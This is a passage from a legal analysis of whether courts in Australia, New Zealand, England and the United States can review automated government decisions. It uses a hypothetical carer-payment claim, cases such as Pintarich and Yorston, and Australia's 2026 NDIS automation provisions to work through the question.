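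An agency may also have power to correct the decision. Kerr said that processes for recalling, correcting, appealing and reviewing decisions were separate from the question of whether a decision had been made. His main example, the slip rule, applies to courts, and a department would ordinarily need its own power to make corrections. Cases such as the High Court's *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002) support treating a seriously defective decision as having no legal effect, but Kerr said only that this option is available "in some circumstances".

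This reply helps answer the objection, but it also reduces the protection that Kerr's view offers. If the department can treat Ms Hale's grant as a nullity because no official was satisfied of the statutory conditions, she may be no better off than under the mental process test. In many cases, the practical difference between the two views would be what the agency has to prove. Under the majority's approach, it could be enough to show that the letter did not match any official's conclusion, whereas Kerr's would require the agency to identify a legal fault serious enough to undo the decision, or find some other power to change it.

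Treating automated outcomes as decisions also affects the agency's duty to explain them. Section 13 of the ADJR Act lets an applicant ask for a written statement of the findings, evidence and reasons behind a decision. Ng and colleagues describe a 2011 tribunal case in which the department's representative could not explain how a computer had worked out a student's rate of youth allowance, because nobody could replicate the calculation any longer. The rate turned out to be correct, but the tribunal member observed that people cannot challenge a decision without a plain English explanation of its basis. Frank Pasquale, responding to Ng in the *Combatting the Code book forum*, argued that in many cases a human should have to give reasons that answer the applicant's arguments. Kerr's test would give Ms Hale a stronger claim to reasons at level 5, but it could not ensure that anyone in the department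 was able to supply them.

### Which outputs look like decisions

Kerr's test works best for a formal letter from an agency about a request someone has made. It is much less clear which online estimates, account balances, reminders and chatbot answers people would take for decisions. For example, most people would probably see the statements of accruing interest that Pintarich continued to receive as a record of the office's accounts. But someone whose only notice of a debt is an automated statement could reasonably think that the agency has decided they owe the money.

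Readers can disagree about the meaning of even a formal letter, as the trial judge and the appeal judges did about the December letter. Kerr referred to the understanding of "the world at large", but he also asked whether anything had put Pintarich himself on notice. These two considerations could lead to different conclusions. If an officer had telephoned Pintarich before he borrowed and told him to ignore the sentence about interest, a stranger would still read the letter as a remission, but Pintarich could not reasonably have done so.

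An agency's normal practices can also be described broadly or narrowly. Celantano was doing normal work when he generated the letter, but he did not normally remit more than $300,000 in interest, which was far above the limit that internal policy set for him. Kerr described the practice broadly, as dealing with requests for remission. A court that described it more narrowly might have reached the opposite result. The same difficulty arises when a department begins issuing refusals through a tool it has never used before, because it has an established practice of deciding claims but not of deciding them by machine. The broader description makes more sense here, because otherwise people would have the least access to a court while a system was new and its faults were still undiscovered.

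Even with these uncertainties, Kerr's test is not necessarily harder to apply than the mental process test. The mental process test requires evidence of what somebody thought, which may be limited if an officer handled hundreds of cases in a day. A court applying Kerr's test can start with the document the person received and how the agency normally communicates. The judges in *Baumgarten* took a similar approach to work out what kind of decision the officer had made.

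### The five levels on this view

Under both Kerr's test and the majority's, there is a decision at levels 1 and 2, where an officer looks up records or reads a machine summary and then refuses Ms Hale's claim, and Ms Hale can challenge the mistake about the insurance money. The tests differ if the officer reaches one conclusion and accidentally sends a letter expressing another. On Kerr's view, the letter would ordinarily still be a decision, even though the officer had done all the thinking herself.

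At level 3, the officer's refusal is also a decision. The software's recommendation is not, because it appears only on a screen inside the department and nobody outside would take it for the department's answer. If the department sent Ms Hale the recommendation in a letter that read like a final refusal, it might be a decision under Kerr's test. She would still have to satisfy *Bond* and *Tang* to use the ADJR Act, because neither Kerr nor the majority changed the requirements that a decision be final and affect legal rights.

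The main advantage of Kerr's view appears at level 4. The officer has authority to refuse claims, approving them is her job, and each applicant receives an ordinary refusal letter. These facts are enough for a decision, or at least a purported one, so the court need not ask whether three seconds were long enough to reach a conclusion about Ms Hale. It could then treat the officer's failure to open the file as a possible legal fault in the refusal.

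At level 5 the refusal letter probably counts as a decision as well. It bears the name of the head of the department, it answers a claim that Ms Hale made, and the department normally refuses claims in this way. Kerr's remarks about automated decision-making support this view. However, he did not have to apply them to a case without an official, and he relied repeatedly on Celantano having authority and having the request before him. A court extending his reasoning to level 5 would have to find that authority elsewhere, either in the legislation or in the department's choice to let the software act in its name.

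## The view that any exercise of public power can be reviewed

Kerr and the majority in *Pintarich* disagreed about what makes something a decision. Courts in several other countries can often avoid that question, because their power to review an act depends mainly on whether a public body was using public power. On this view, the amount of human thought behind an outcome may affect whether it was lawful, but not whether a court can review it. In a recent case about a computer-generated criminal record, New Zealand's courts disagreed about how far this view extends.

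### The fault in Mr Yorston's record

The New Zealand Ministry of Justice gives people a report of their criminal convictions on request. Software fills in the report from the courts' case management system. When Allan Yorston asked for his report in November 2023, it gave the sentencing date as the date of each conviction, although the convictions had come earlier. For one group of charges, it gave 15 August 2007 as the date of both conviction and sentence, although the court had entered the convictions on 19 March. The software showed the correct conviction date until the court passed sentence, and then replaced it with the sentencing date.

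Yorston believed that someone at the Ministry had maliciously falsified his record, and he applied for judicial review without a lawyer. The government first prepared evidence that the convictions were genuine, but Yorston did not dispute that. The judge then adjourned the hearing so the government could investigate the dates, and the Ministry found the fault. It sent Yorston a new report that left out the conviction dates.

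In the High Court of New Zealand's *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2025), Justice Radich held that the new report had resolved the problem, and that the court had no power to hear the claim anyway. (New Zealand's High Court sits below its Court of Appeal and Supreme Court, unlike Australia's.) Under the Judicial Review Procedure Act 2016, New Zealand courts can review the use of a statutory power. They can also review other uses of public power under common law, which is judge-made law. Radich thought that filling in the report involved neither kind of power. No individual had taken part in compiling it, and the task was "wholly administrative" and "essentially mechanical". It was therefore "not readily susceptible" to the kind of error that justifies judicial review.

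Radich added that "things might be different" if the Ministry had delegated to software a decision that would otherwise be an exercise of statutory or public power. The software in Yorston's case compiled information but did not decide any claim. The refusal Ms Hale receives at level 5 is much closer to the situation Radich left open, so even his narrow approach might allow a court to review it.

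### What "mechanical" meant in the older cases

Radich took the word "mechanical" from two cases in which people did the work. In the first, the research company AgResearch applied to import new organisms and test them in containment. The campaign group GE Free NZ argued that the application was too generic for the regulator to assess the risks, and the High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2010, holding that registering an application was essentially mechanical. The regulator had no express power to reject the application at that stage and would consider whether it had enough information later, when deciding whether to approve the proposal.

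In *G E Free NZ in Food and the Environment Incorporated v AgResearch* (2010), the Supreme Court, New Zealand's highest court, refused GE Free NZ permission to appeal again. The judges said that, before the regulator had considered the application, it would be appropriate only "in the rarest of cases" for the High Court to use its discretion to intervene over insufficient information. This was an objection to the timing of the challenge, and a court that should rarely use its discretion to review something still has the power to do so.

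The second case, in 2013, concerned the oil company Anadarko's plan to drill deep-water exploration wells. Greenpeace argued that the Environmental Protection Authority should not have accepted the company's impact assessment as complete, because it lacked detailed plans for dealing with a well blowout. Justice MacKenzie found that the authority's role at that stage was limited to checking whether the application contained the information listed in the legislation, the NZ Herald reported. An engineering firm had twice advised the authority not to accept the assessment as complete. According to the NZ Herald, the authority followed this advice in July but accepted the assessment in September.

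The authority's staff had expert advice to consider, and they reached different conclusions at different times. Their task was mechanical only in the sense that the legislation left the authority little choice about what to check. Whether a task is mechanical does not depend on whether it is automated. Dividing Ms Hale's $9,100 insurance payout by 13 weeks is mechanical even if an officer does it by hand. Assessing whether she provides "constant care" still requires judgment when the department gives the task to a machine.

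### The Court of Appeal's answer

Yorston appealed. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), three judges of the Court of Appeal of New Zealand dismissed the appeal but disagreed with Radich about whether the court could review the report. Justice Cull, writing for all three, pointed out that the Ministry had adopted the computer systems and still managed and operated them. Police, courts and judges used the data every day, particularly for sentencing. Producing the reports therefore involved the government's executive powers and "must be amenable to review". The Ministry had accessed the records lawfully, but it also seemed to the judges to be ultimately responsible for their accuracy.

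The judges relied on *New Zealand King Salmon v Marlborough District Council* (2018), in which Justice Clark of the High Court considered the AgResearch and Greenpeace cases. Clark thought that a court can in principle review any exercise of public power, so those cases did not put mechanical acts beyond review. If someone challenges a "mechanistic" decision, Clark said, the question is what the limits of review are, "rather than whether the power is reviewable at all".

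The government relied on *Jones v Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025), in which a man complained that the state accident insurer had destroyed his file. The High Court struck out his claim, ending the case without a full hearing. It treated the destruction as an administrative act, and found no error of law because the insurer's standard practice was to destroy files after ten years. Under Clark's approach, a court could have reached the same result by accepting that it had power to review the destruction, then dismissing the claim because the insurer had done nothing unlawful.

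Clark's approach also makes better sense of Radich's reasoning. If a mechanical task is not readily susceptible to legal error, most challenges to it will fail, but that does not explain why a court should be unable to hear a challenge when an error has occurred.

The law firm Simpson Grierson wrote in *Automation under review* that the ruling put agencies on notice that automated and AI-driven decisions are not beyond judicial review, but acknowledged that the court had not finally decided the point. The Ministry had already corrected the errors, so the appeal was moot, with no live dispute left to resolve. The judges would have dismissed it whatever they thought about reviewability. Their remarks on reviewability were therefore unnecessary to the result and do not strictly bind later courts, although High Court judges will probably give them considerable weight.

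The Court of Appeal of New Zealand also left the limits of review for another case, and these may be the harder problem. Judicial review requires a legal fault, and it is not obvious which legal fault a wrong date involves. New Zealand's Privacy Act requires agencies to take reasonable steps to check that personal information is accurate before they use or disclose it. People generally cannot enforce that duty directly in court, but they can ask the agency for a correction and complain to the Privacy Commissioner, and some disputes can go to a specialist tribunal. Yorston might have persuaded a court that it could review his report and still have lost because he could not identify a ground of review.

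In July 2026, the Supreme Court of New Zealand ended the litigation by refusing Yorston permission to appeal (*Yorston v Attorney-General*, 2026). The court described the lower courts' disagreement but did not say which was right. It thought accurate criminal records were important to the administration of justice, but it also thought Yorston had already achieved everything he could through judicial review.

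### Orders against an officer in Australia

In Australia, review under section 75(v) of the Constitution and section 39B(1) of the Judiciary Act does not require a "decision". Both sections provide for three kinds of order against an officer of the Commonwealth: mandamus, which orders the officer to perform a public duty; prohibition, which stops the officer from exceeding a power; and an injunction, which can restrain other unlawful conduct. Automation creates a difficulty because these orders must bind a person.

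Courts have taken "officer" to mean someone the Commonwealth appointed directly and can remove, and who accepted an office and a salary. Johnson and Harradine therefore doubt that software could qualify. At level 5, Ms Hale would probably have no claim under section 75(v) if the software were the only possible defendant.

But Ms Hale can sue the head of the department instead of the software, because the head is an officer and has the duty to determine her claim. The automated refusal might be invalid because the software misapplied the definition of income, or because nobody with authority refused the claim. In either case, the department would still have to determine the claim lawfully, and a court could use mandamus to order this. If the software had instead calculated a debt, she could ask for an order stopping officials from collecting it.

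The argument that no human made a decision may help her on this route, because the head of the department may then not yet have performed a duty.

A gap could still arise if legislation gave the power to a private company that ran the software and no official had any related duty, or if a faulty risk score harmed someone without any officer having to act on it. Two other provisions make this less likely. Section 75(iii) of the Constitution covers cases in which the Commonwealth is a party, and section 39B(1A)(c) of the Judiciary Act covers most matters arising under federal legislation. Neither requires the claimant to identify an officer, although the claimant still needs a legal fault and a suitable remedy.

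These routes only partly replace the ADJR Act. Mandamus and prohibition generally require a jurisdictional error, which is an error serious enough to take the official outside the limits of their power. The ADJR Act covers errors of law more broadly and gives many applicants a right to written reasons. Someone who fails to show a "decision" under the Act may therefore lose these advantages even if a constitutional claim is available.

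### Public functions in England

The English courts' procedural rules allow claims for judicial review of "a decision, action or failure to act" in relation to the exercise of a public function. A claimant therefore has little reason to argue about whether a computer-generated refusal is a decision or an action. The threshold dispute is usually about whether the function is public.

The leading case is *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987). The panel regulated company takeovers in London, but its powers came from neither legislation nor a contract. The English Court of Appeal held that it could review the panel because of the public importance of the panel's work and the consequences of its rulings, although the claim failed. Sir John Donaldson, who gave the leading judgment, expected that courts would normally let the panel's rulings stand during a takeover bid and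 correct any legal errors for future cases.

English courts have also reviewed outcomes that depended on automated calculations. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), four working mothers challenged how the government counted their wages for universal credit, a monthly welfare benefit. Their employers paid them early when payday fell on a weekend or a public holiday, so the system could count two months' wages in one benefit month and none in another. This made their payments fluctuate and left them worse off. The Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted irrationally by not making an exception for this problem. Its ruling did not depend on whether an official had thought about any particular month's payment.

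This helps Ms Hale, who also complains about how software counted her money. Deciding who receives a welfare benefit is plainly a public function, so an English court would have little difficulty finding that her case meets the threshold at any of the five levels.

### Final agency action in the United States

The main American statute on judicial review, the Administrative Procedure Act, generally allows people to challenge "final agency action". The action must complete the agency's decision-making process and have legal consequences. These conditions resemble the requirements in *Bond* and *Tang*, and do not expressly include a mental process. Litigation over student visa records shows how courts apply them when an agency has used a database to process many cases quickly.

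In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security compared its list of international students with a national crime database, which includes missing persons and people who were arrested but not convicted. The *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) records Andre Watson, a senior official, describing the process under questioning. Over two to three weeks, 10 to 20 employees and some contractors ran just under 1.3 million names in batches, which produced more than 16,000 hits. After checking that the records matched the right people, staff referred more than 6,400 names to the State Department.

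The State Department revoked more than 3,000 visas. It also identified students whose visas had expired, and told Homeland Security to terminate both groups' records in SEVIS, the government's database of international students. Watson said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case. The judge, Ana Reyes, had already said "there was no process", only one email with a list of people and another saying to get rid of them all. It remains unclear whether individual review spared any student, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics.

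One of the students was Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian citizen who had completed a master's degree in Texas. Police had arrested her for shoplifting in 2023, but the charge was dismissed after she took an awareness course and did community service. Her spreadsheet entry was marked "DISMISSED". In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of Homeland Security, terminated her record anyway, without warning her or giving her an opportunity to respond.

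In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, decided in March 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's argument that terminating a SEVIS record was not a final agency action because it did not end the student's lawful status. She called the thoroughness of the agency's process "questionable", but said the process ended when the agency terminated the record. Termination had legal consequences, because the government told students in its own guidance that they could no longer work and had to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately.

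Sooknanan then held that the termination was arbitrary and capricious, the Act's term for unreasonable or inadequately explained action. A dismissed misdemeanour charge was not a legal ground for ending a student's status, and the agency could not explain why it had treated the charge as one. The agency's failure to consider the case properly helped Bushireddy win and did not prevent the court from hearing her claim.

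*Bushireddy* supports the view that the quality of human consideration is irrelevant to the threshold. It is weaker authority for reviewing an outcome that no human considered at all, because staff checked the database matches and passed on lists for termination, though their checks may have been very limited. In *Mashatti v. Lyons*, another of the student cases, the government said it had a "verified match" between the student and an arrest for driving while intoxicated, but did not know how the charge had ended. Staff had apparently confirmed his identity without finding out whether he was convicted.

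Sooknanan noted that no court could review the State Department's decisions to revoke the visas, although Watson had testified that the department conducted its own analysis. In the American cases, then, a court could review a termination made with very little thought, but not a visa revocation, however carefully considered.

Trial courts made these rulings, although Sooknanan said that every court to consider the question had reached the same conclusion about finality. The government has appealed in at least one related case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *J.C. v. Noem*, the government appealed a California injunction in July 2025, arguing that the order was too broad and that the agency had already reactivated the students' records.

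The agency had also restored Bushireddy's record, but Sooknanan refused to treat her case as moot because the agency had not made "absolutely clear" that it would not terminate her record again for a similar reason, and the earlier termination would stay in the record's history. The New Zealand courts were much more willing to treat a correction as the end of the dispute. When Radich ruled, the Ministry had given Yorston an accurate report but was still considering what to do about the software. Under the American approach, the appeal judges might have had to decide what the limits of review were.

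### Would courts have to review every printout?

The obvious objection is that government software produces an enormous amount of routine output. If all of it involves public power, people could ask a court to review every reminder, account balance and database entry. This would be costly even if most claims failed, and it could delay an agency's work, since an applicant could challenge a document long before the agency had decided anything. Chief Justice Mason had a similar concern in *Bond* about litigation over intermediate conclusions.

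Supporters of broad review can reply that courts already have several ways to limit claims. A claimant needs standing, meaning a sufficient interest in the matter. The search in the American exercise produced no hits for most of the 1.3 million students, and those students would struggle to show that it had changed their position. A court may also decline to intervene because the agency has not finished considering the case, as in the AgResearch litigation.

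Courts also consider whether the error was material, meaning that it could have made a difference. The High Court of Australia's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration* (2024) ordinarily requires a realistic possibility that the outcome would have been different without the error. Ms Hale can easily meet this standard, because without the insurance payout her income is below the limit. If the software had only misspelled her street, her claim would fail.

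Finally, a court can refuse a remedy that would be pointless or that the claimant could reasonably seek elsewhere. New Zealand's privacy complaints process, for example, might be a better way to correct a date in a report. But the claimant must be able to use the alternative. In *Bushireddy*, the government argued that the student should have relied on the American Privacy Act, but only citizens and permanent residents can sue under it.

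Courts still spend time on weak claims under these limits, because a judge has to consider each claim to apply them. Yorston's case took three hearing days in the High Court and then two attempts to appeal. But a strict threshold also leads to litigation, and it excludes strong claims along with weak ones. The government agreed to look into Yorston's complaint without conceding that the court could review it. If the government had relied on the threshold from the beginning, and Radich had ruled in its favour straight away, the fault might never have been discovered.

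The reply is therefore convincing for final outcomes such as refusals and debts, but less so for output in the middle of a process, because a court cannot easily tell whether a mistake is material before the agency has reached an outcome. The Supreme Court's approach in the AgResearch litigation is sensible for those cases, since it lets courts intervene but only in unusual situations.

### How the view treats Ms Hale's claim

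On this view, a court can review the refusal of Ms Hale's claim at all five levels, because the department uses a statutory power to refuse it each time. Even at level 5, the court does not need to find an official who considered the claim, or to ask how an ordinary reader would understand the letter. The department chose to use the software and is responsible for that use, much as the Court of Appeal of New Zealand said of the Ministry.

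The view could also allow Ms Hale to challenge some outputs that Kerr's test would exclude. The machine summary at level 2 resembles Yorston's report, because software compiles it from existing records and other people then rely on it. Normally she would do better to challenge the refusal, and a court would probably tell her to. But suppose the department corrects the refusal and leaves the summary on her file, where a housing agency later finds the income figure of $1,220 a week. If the department would not correct the summary, she would have a good reason to challenge it separately. Under the ADJR Act, *Bond* and *Tang* would probably prevent that challenge.

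The level of human involvement still matters when the court considers the grounds of review. At level 5, for example, Ms Hale can argue that the Act did not allow the department to leave the refusal to a machine. Whether that argument succeeds depends on who or what the legislation permits to exercise the power.

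## The view that legislation should say whose decision it is

Parliament can specify in advance who or what may exercise a power and who is responsible for the result. A deeming provision is a statutory rule that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official or agency, even if no official knew about the case. Someone who receives an automated refusal then has a decision to challenge and an official or agency to sue, and a court need not choose between Kerr's view and the majority's in *Pintarich*. Critics answer that such a rule assigns responsibility for the decision without requiring anyone to consider the case.

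Australia has had deeming provisions since at least 2001. In August 2026 its Parliament passed a much more detailed set for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The new provisions let a computer take steps that depend on an official's state of mind.

### How a deeming provision works

If the Act governing Ms Hale's carer payment contained a deeming provision, it would begin by allowing the head of the department to arrange for a program to decide claims. Without that permission, Ms Hale could argue at level 5 that the Act gave the power to the head of the department and not to a machine. In guidance updated in March 2026, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel told agencies that a system needs "express legislative authority" to make a decision under legislation. The office adds that its guidance is not a comprehensive statement of the law, so a court might still find that a particular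 Act allows automation by implication.

The Act would then attribute the program's refusal to the head of the department. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects legislation to nominate, by title or position, a natural person with ultimate responsibility for the decision, usually a minister or agency head. Somewhat inconsistently, it also lets drafters nominate an agency that has its own legal personality. For example, section 66 of the *Business Names Registration Act 2011*, which Kerr cited in *Pintarich*, attributes a program's decisions to the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). Under section 75(v) of the Constitution, an agency may be a less useful defendant than a person because it may not count as an officer.

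Many deeming provisions also allow the official to substitute a new decision for the computer's. If the head of the department learned that the software was counting insurance payouts as wages, he or she could replace Ms Hale's refusal with a grant, without waiting for her to complain. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises agencies to work out how this power fits with ordinary review, including whether a person can seek merits review of the substituted decision and whether the official who made it may also conduct an internal review.

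Because the deeming provision treats the refusal as a decision by the head of the department, a court applying the ADJR Act would not have to look for a human mental process. Ms Hale would still have to meet the requirements in *Bond* and *Tang*, which she could do because the refusal is final and disposes of her claim. She could ask the head of the department for written reasons and argue that the program misapplied the definition of income. The deeming provision would not excuse that mistake, because the head of the department has no power to misapply the definition either.

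A deeming provision could, however, deprive Ms Hale of another argument. Without one, she might ask for mandamus on the basis that nobody with authority had yet decided her claim. She could not argue this if the Act treated the computer's refusal as a decision by the head of the department.

A deeming provision would not necessarily have helped Mr Pintarich either. These provisions cover decisions that a program makes, and the tax office's letter template did not make a decision.

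### How the NDIS provisions became law

The NDIS pays for services and equipment for people with permanent and significant disability. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of parliament, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government stated in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) that the agency running the scheme processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day and could not handle that number manually.

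Two court cases had made the legal basis for this processing look uncertain. In the first, a Melbourne provider sued because the agency had held back claims worth more than half a million dollars to check them manually. The agency argued that there was no decision for a court to review, because the NDIS legislation itself fixed what was payable and officers only worked out the amount. In *Northern Disability Services Pty Ltd v National Disability Insurance Agency*, Justice Horan (2024) rejected this argument, held that a payment decision under section 45 of the NDIS Act is reviewable under the ADJR Act, and ordered the agency to decide the claims immediately.

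A year later another provider challenged the agency's rejection of 6,362 claims. Justice Kennett (2025), in *Maysan Holdings Pty Ltd v National Disability Insurance Agency*, thought it arguable that the rejections were not reviewable decisions, but followed Horan because neither side disputed the earlier ruling. Kennett explained that, under that ruling, whoever decides a claim must be the agency's chief executive officer (CEO) or the CEO's delegate, and must be satisfied that the amount is payable. Satisfaction is a state of mind, an "actual persuasion" that something is so.

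Officers had examined the claims in that case, but an agency manager testified that software assessed the risk of every claim submitted through the online portal and automatically paid those with no risk factors. No person is persuaded of anything about a claim paid this way. Kennett did not have to decide whether the automatic payments were valid, and said that having officers assess every claim would obviously be a poor use of resources. Still, on Kennett's reasoning, the agency had good reason to want express authority.

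The government introduced a bill on 14 May 2026. The House of Representatives amended it on 1 July. Its only change to the automation provisions required certain details to be published seven days in advance, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Senate made many more changes on 18 August, but the department's summary, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation.

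Parliament passed the bill on 19 August (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026), and it received royal assent the next day (abilityNEWS, 2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists it as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force (*National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*, 2026). The automation provisions therefore appear to have become law in the form the revised memorandum describes, with a start date seven days after assent.

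### Automating a state of mind

The main provision, section 59B, lets the CEO arrange in writing for computer programs to take "administrative action" under the CEO's oversight. The term covers making a decision or part of one, refusing to make one, and related steps such as sending a notice. The NDIS Act treats whatever a program does as the CEO's action "for all purposes".

At first this applies to four sections of the NDIS Act, which deal with payment claims, maximum prices and the contents of older support plans. The minister can add other sections through an instrument that Parliament may disallow. The government is considering adding the age and residency rules for joining the scheme. It has not yet decided how far to automate a new method of planning people's support.

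Section 59B(4) is unusual because it allows a program to take action that involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told the public that the bill allowed computers to do "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments", which barely suggests that programs could exercise discretion or judgement.

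The power is limited, though. Before a program can make any of these judgements, the CEO must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" that lists particular circumstances and the result that must always follow from each. The CEO must be satisfied that a computer can determine whether each circumstance exists, and that the result is one the CEO could have reached. In the Parliament of Australia memorandum's schematic example, the answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and always no if E, F, G or H is present. A case that fits none of them goes to a human.

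The rule on late claims shows how this might work. From 1 December 2026, a provider must generally claim within 90 days of supplying a service, and the agency may pay only if the CEO is "satisfied" that the claim is in time. Suppose a provider claims on day 60. The program calculates from the two dates that the claim is in time, and the NDIS Act treats the CEO as satisfied. The CEO does not actually form a view, but it is hard to see what doing so would add.

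Suppose a participant who manages her own funding lodges a claim on day 95 because she was in hospital. The CEO can accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances, so the program should not reject a claim just because it is late. The system does what the government promised if the instrument sends such claims to an officer, but if the instrument rejects every claim made after day 90, the program applies the time limit without the exception Parliament included.

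In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) called the automation of discretion the most radical part of the bill's automation provisions. They believed no Australian law had expressly authorised it before. They argued that judgements about disabled people's needs depend on individual circumstances that software tends to oversimplify, and that Parliament should generally forbid automating such judgements unless the result clearly benefits the person.

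The express wording of the NDIS provisions is probably new, but the reach of the power may not be. Section 66 covers ASIC's decisions about business names without separating simple ones from discretionary ones, and it does not require ASIC to publish its rules first. The NDIS provisions are more careful than section 66 in that respect, and they deal with much more important matters than business names.

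The better criticism is about who enforces the limits. The CEO judges whether a circumstance is objective enough for a computer, and Parliament cannot disallow the resulting instrument. The House's July amendment requires the CEO to publish a draft seven days before making the instrument, which gives people time to read it but no right to a response. Brennan and colleagues also complained that all the government's examples involved rejecting claims. The revised memorandum added an example of software approving cheap, routine equipment, but the NDIS Act does not confine automation to approvals.

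### What a court reviews when the state of mind is a fiction

When an Australian statute requires an official to be satisfied of something, a court examines whether the official understood the law, considered what the statute required and reached a conclusion that a reasonable person could reach. It does not decide whether the official was correct. This kind of review assumes that the official had reasons. If a program rejected the claim and the CEO never saw it, the CEO had no reasons for the court to examine.

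A court could instead review the rule that the program applied. The instrument shows what the CEO decided about cases of that kind, so the court can compare it with the NDIS Act. The court can also ask whether the circumstances listed in the instrument existed and whether the program followed the instrument. For the participant who was in hospital, the error would be that the rule left out exceptional circumstances.

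Kennett described a fault that illustrates the shift. An officer would arguably make an error of law if the evidence persuaded her that a claim was payable but she rejected it because a policy required a specific document. A program cannot be persuaded, so it cannot act against its own conclusion. But if its rules reject every claim that lacks the document, a court could ask directly whether the NDIS Act allows such a rule. In some ways this is easier than reconstructing what an officer thought.

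Other grounds become harder to use. People often complain that an official did not genuinely consider their case. At level 5 that is always true, so if it made the decision unlawful, the power to automate would be useless. A court would therefore probably read the deeming provision as removing this complaint, at least where the instrument properly covers the case. Here, attribution does deprive the person affected of a ground of review.

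The NDIS Act also requires the CEO to take all reasonable steps, such as testing the program and getting legal advice, to ensure that it does only what the CEO could lawfully do. But failing to take those steps does not invalidate the program's decisions. The government reasoned in the Parliament of Australia memorandum that doubt about the validity of thousands of decisions a day could interrupt people's support. It also said the rule would not affect access to judicial review.

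This is true of access to judicial review. A participant can still ask a court to set aside a decision that breaches the NDIS Act, and a note in the legislation confirms that a decision may be invalid even if the CEO took every reasonable step. But she cannot win simply by proving that nobody tested the software, or that the agency failed to tell her a computer made the decision. Without that notice, she may not know what to look for.

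She might prefer to challenge the instrument before the program applies it to her. The government regards these instruments as administrative, which would help her under the ADJR Act. *Tang* would probably be an obstacle, since an instrument that sets out how the agency will handle future claims does not by itself change anyone's rights. Similarly, Kennett refused to review the agency's decision to check all of one provider's claims manually because the legislation gave the provider no right to any particular technology or depth of analysis.

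A deeming provision also does not help someone affected by an outcome that the legislation does not treat as a decision. The Parliament of Australia memorandum explains that some NDIS rules, such as the new section on renewing support plans, are self-executing, meaning that the result follows by law once certain facts exist. Software can apply such a rule without express authority, and there is no decision to attribute to the CEO. Brennan and colleagues objected that a fair renewal seems to require considering whether the person's circumstances have changed. If Parliament made Ms Hale's income test self-executing, she could have more trouble finding a reviewable decision than she has now.

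### Who can correct the computer

Under section 59B(7), the CEO can substitute a new decision if satisfied that the program's decision was "not correct or preferable". The CEO can backdate the new decision to the day of the old one, which helps a participant who should have had the money from the start. But the provision is not limited to changes in the participant's favour. Someone like Mr Pintarich, who had relied on a favourable computer decision, could show that a decision had been made, but the CEO could still replace it.

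The CEO cannot delegate this power or any of the other automation powers. The government wanted responsibility to stay at the top of the agency. Brennan and colleagues predicted a bottleneck, because every request would go to the CEO's office and junior staff could not fix obvious mistakes. They also noted that the CEO has no duty to consider a request. A bottleneck is plausible for individual errors, given hundreds of thousands of claims a day. The power seems better suited to faults that affect many people at once, such as a program that miscounts the 90 days.

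They also raised a concern about internal review. The NDIS Act bars officials from reviewing decisions they were involved in making. If the CEO counts as having made every automated decision, the CEO might be unable to review any of them. Section 59B(6) largely resolves this by providing that the bar does not stop the CEO from personally reviewing a computer's decision. Other officials can presumably conduct internal reviews too, because the ban on delegation covers only the automation powers. Strangely, it seems that only the CEO can correct a decision before review, but any authorised reviewer can do so afterwards.

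People also keep the right to merits review where they would have had it for a human's decision. But that right may be worth less if the important step comes before the decision that can be reviewed. The agency plans to base new support plans on an assessment tool called I-CAN. According to news reports cited by Brennan and colleagues, staff would interview the participant but could not alter the plan the tool generated. They could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. The health department has described the assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan" and not as a reviewable decision in its own right. The tribunal could then order a new assessment but could not change the budget.

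That would be a considerable loss. In 2024–25, the tribunal process led to a different outcome in 73% of the cases people brought against the agency. This figure is weak evidence about software, and people with strong cases are more likely to apply. Attributing the final plan to the CEO would not restore the tribunal's power over the assessment.

### The aged care tool and the missing general law

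Since July 2024, human assessors in Australia's aged care system have used the Integrated Assessment Tool to work out how much support an older person should receive. Brennan and colleagues reported that the assessors had to accept the tool's result. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review, and demand for help from advocates had risen by half. The requests do not give an error rate without the total number of assessments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation.

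Kate Chaney, an independent MP, says in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the government later allowed staff to override the tool, but only where its result is "clearly incorrect", and only after a Senate revolt. If the same limit applied to Ms Hale's claim, an officer could correct the mistake about the insurance money, which is obvious from the bank statements. But the officer might not be able to change a doubtful conclusion that Ms Hale does not provide "constant care", because reasonable people could disagree about it.

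The older person already had an assessor to talk to and a department to complain about, but no one had the authority to reach a different conclusion. A deeming provision would not have solved that problem.

Some reformers therefore want one law for the whole of government. The royal commission into the robodebt program recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. Brennan and colleagues wrote that the Attorney-General's Department had consulted on the idea from late 2024 but had published no conclusions by the end of May 2026. They also wanted the government to audit the existing deeming provisions, because agencies had obtained them one at a time and often without safeguards.

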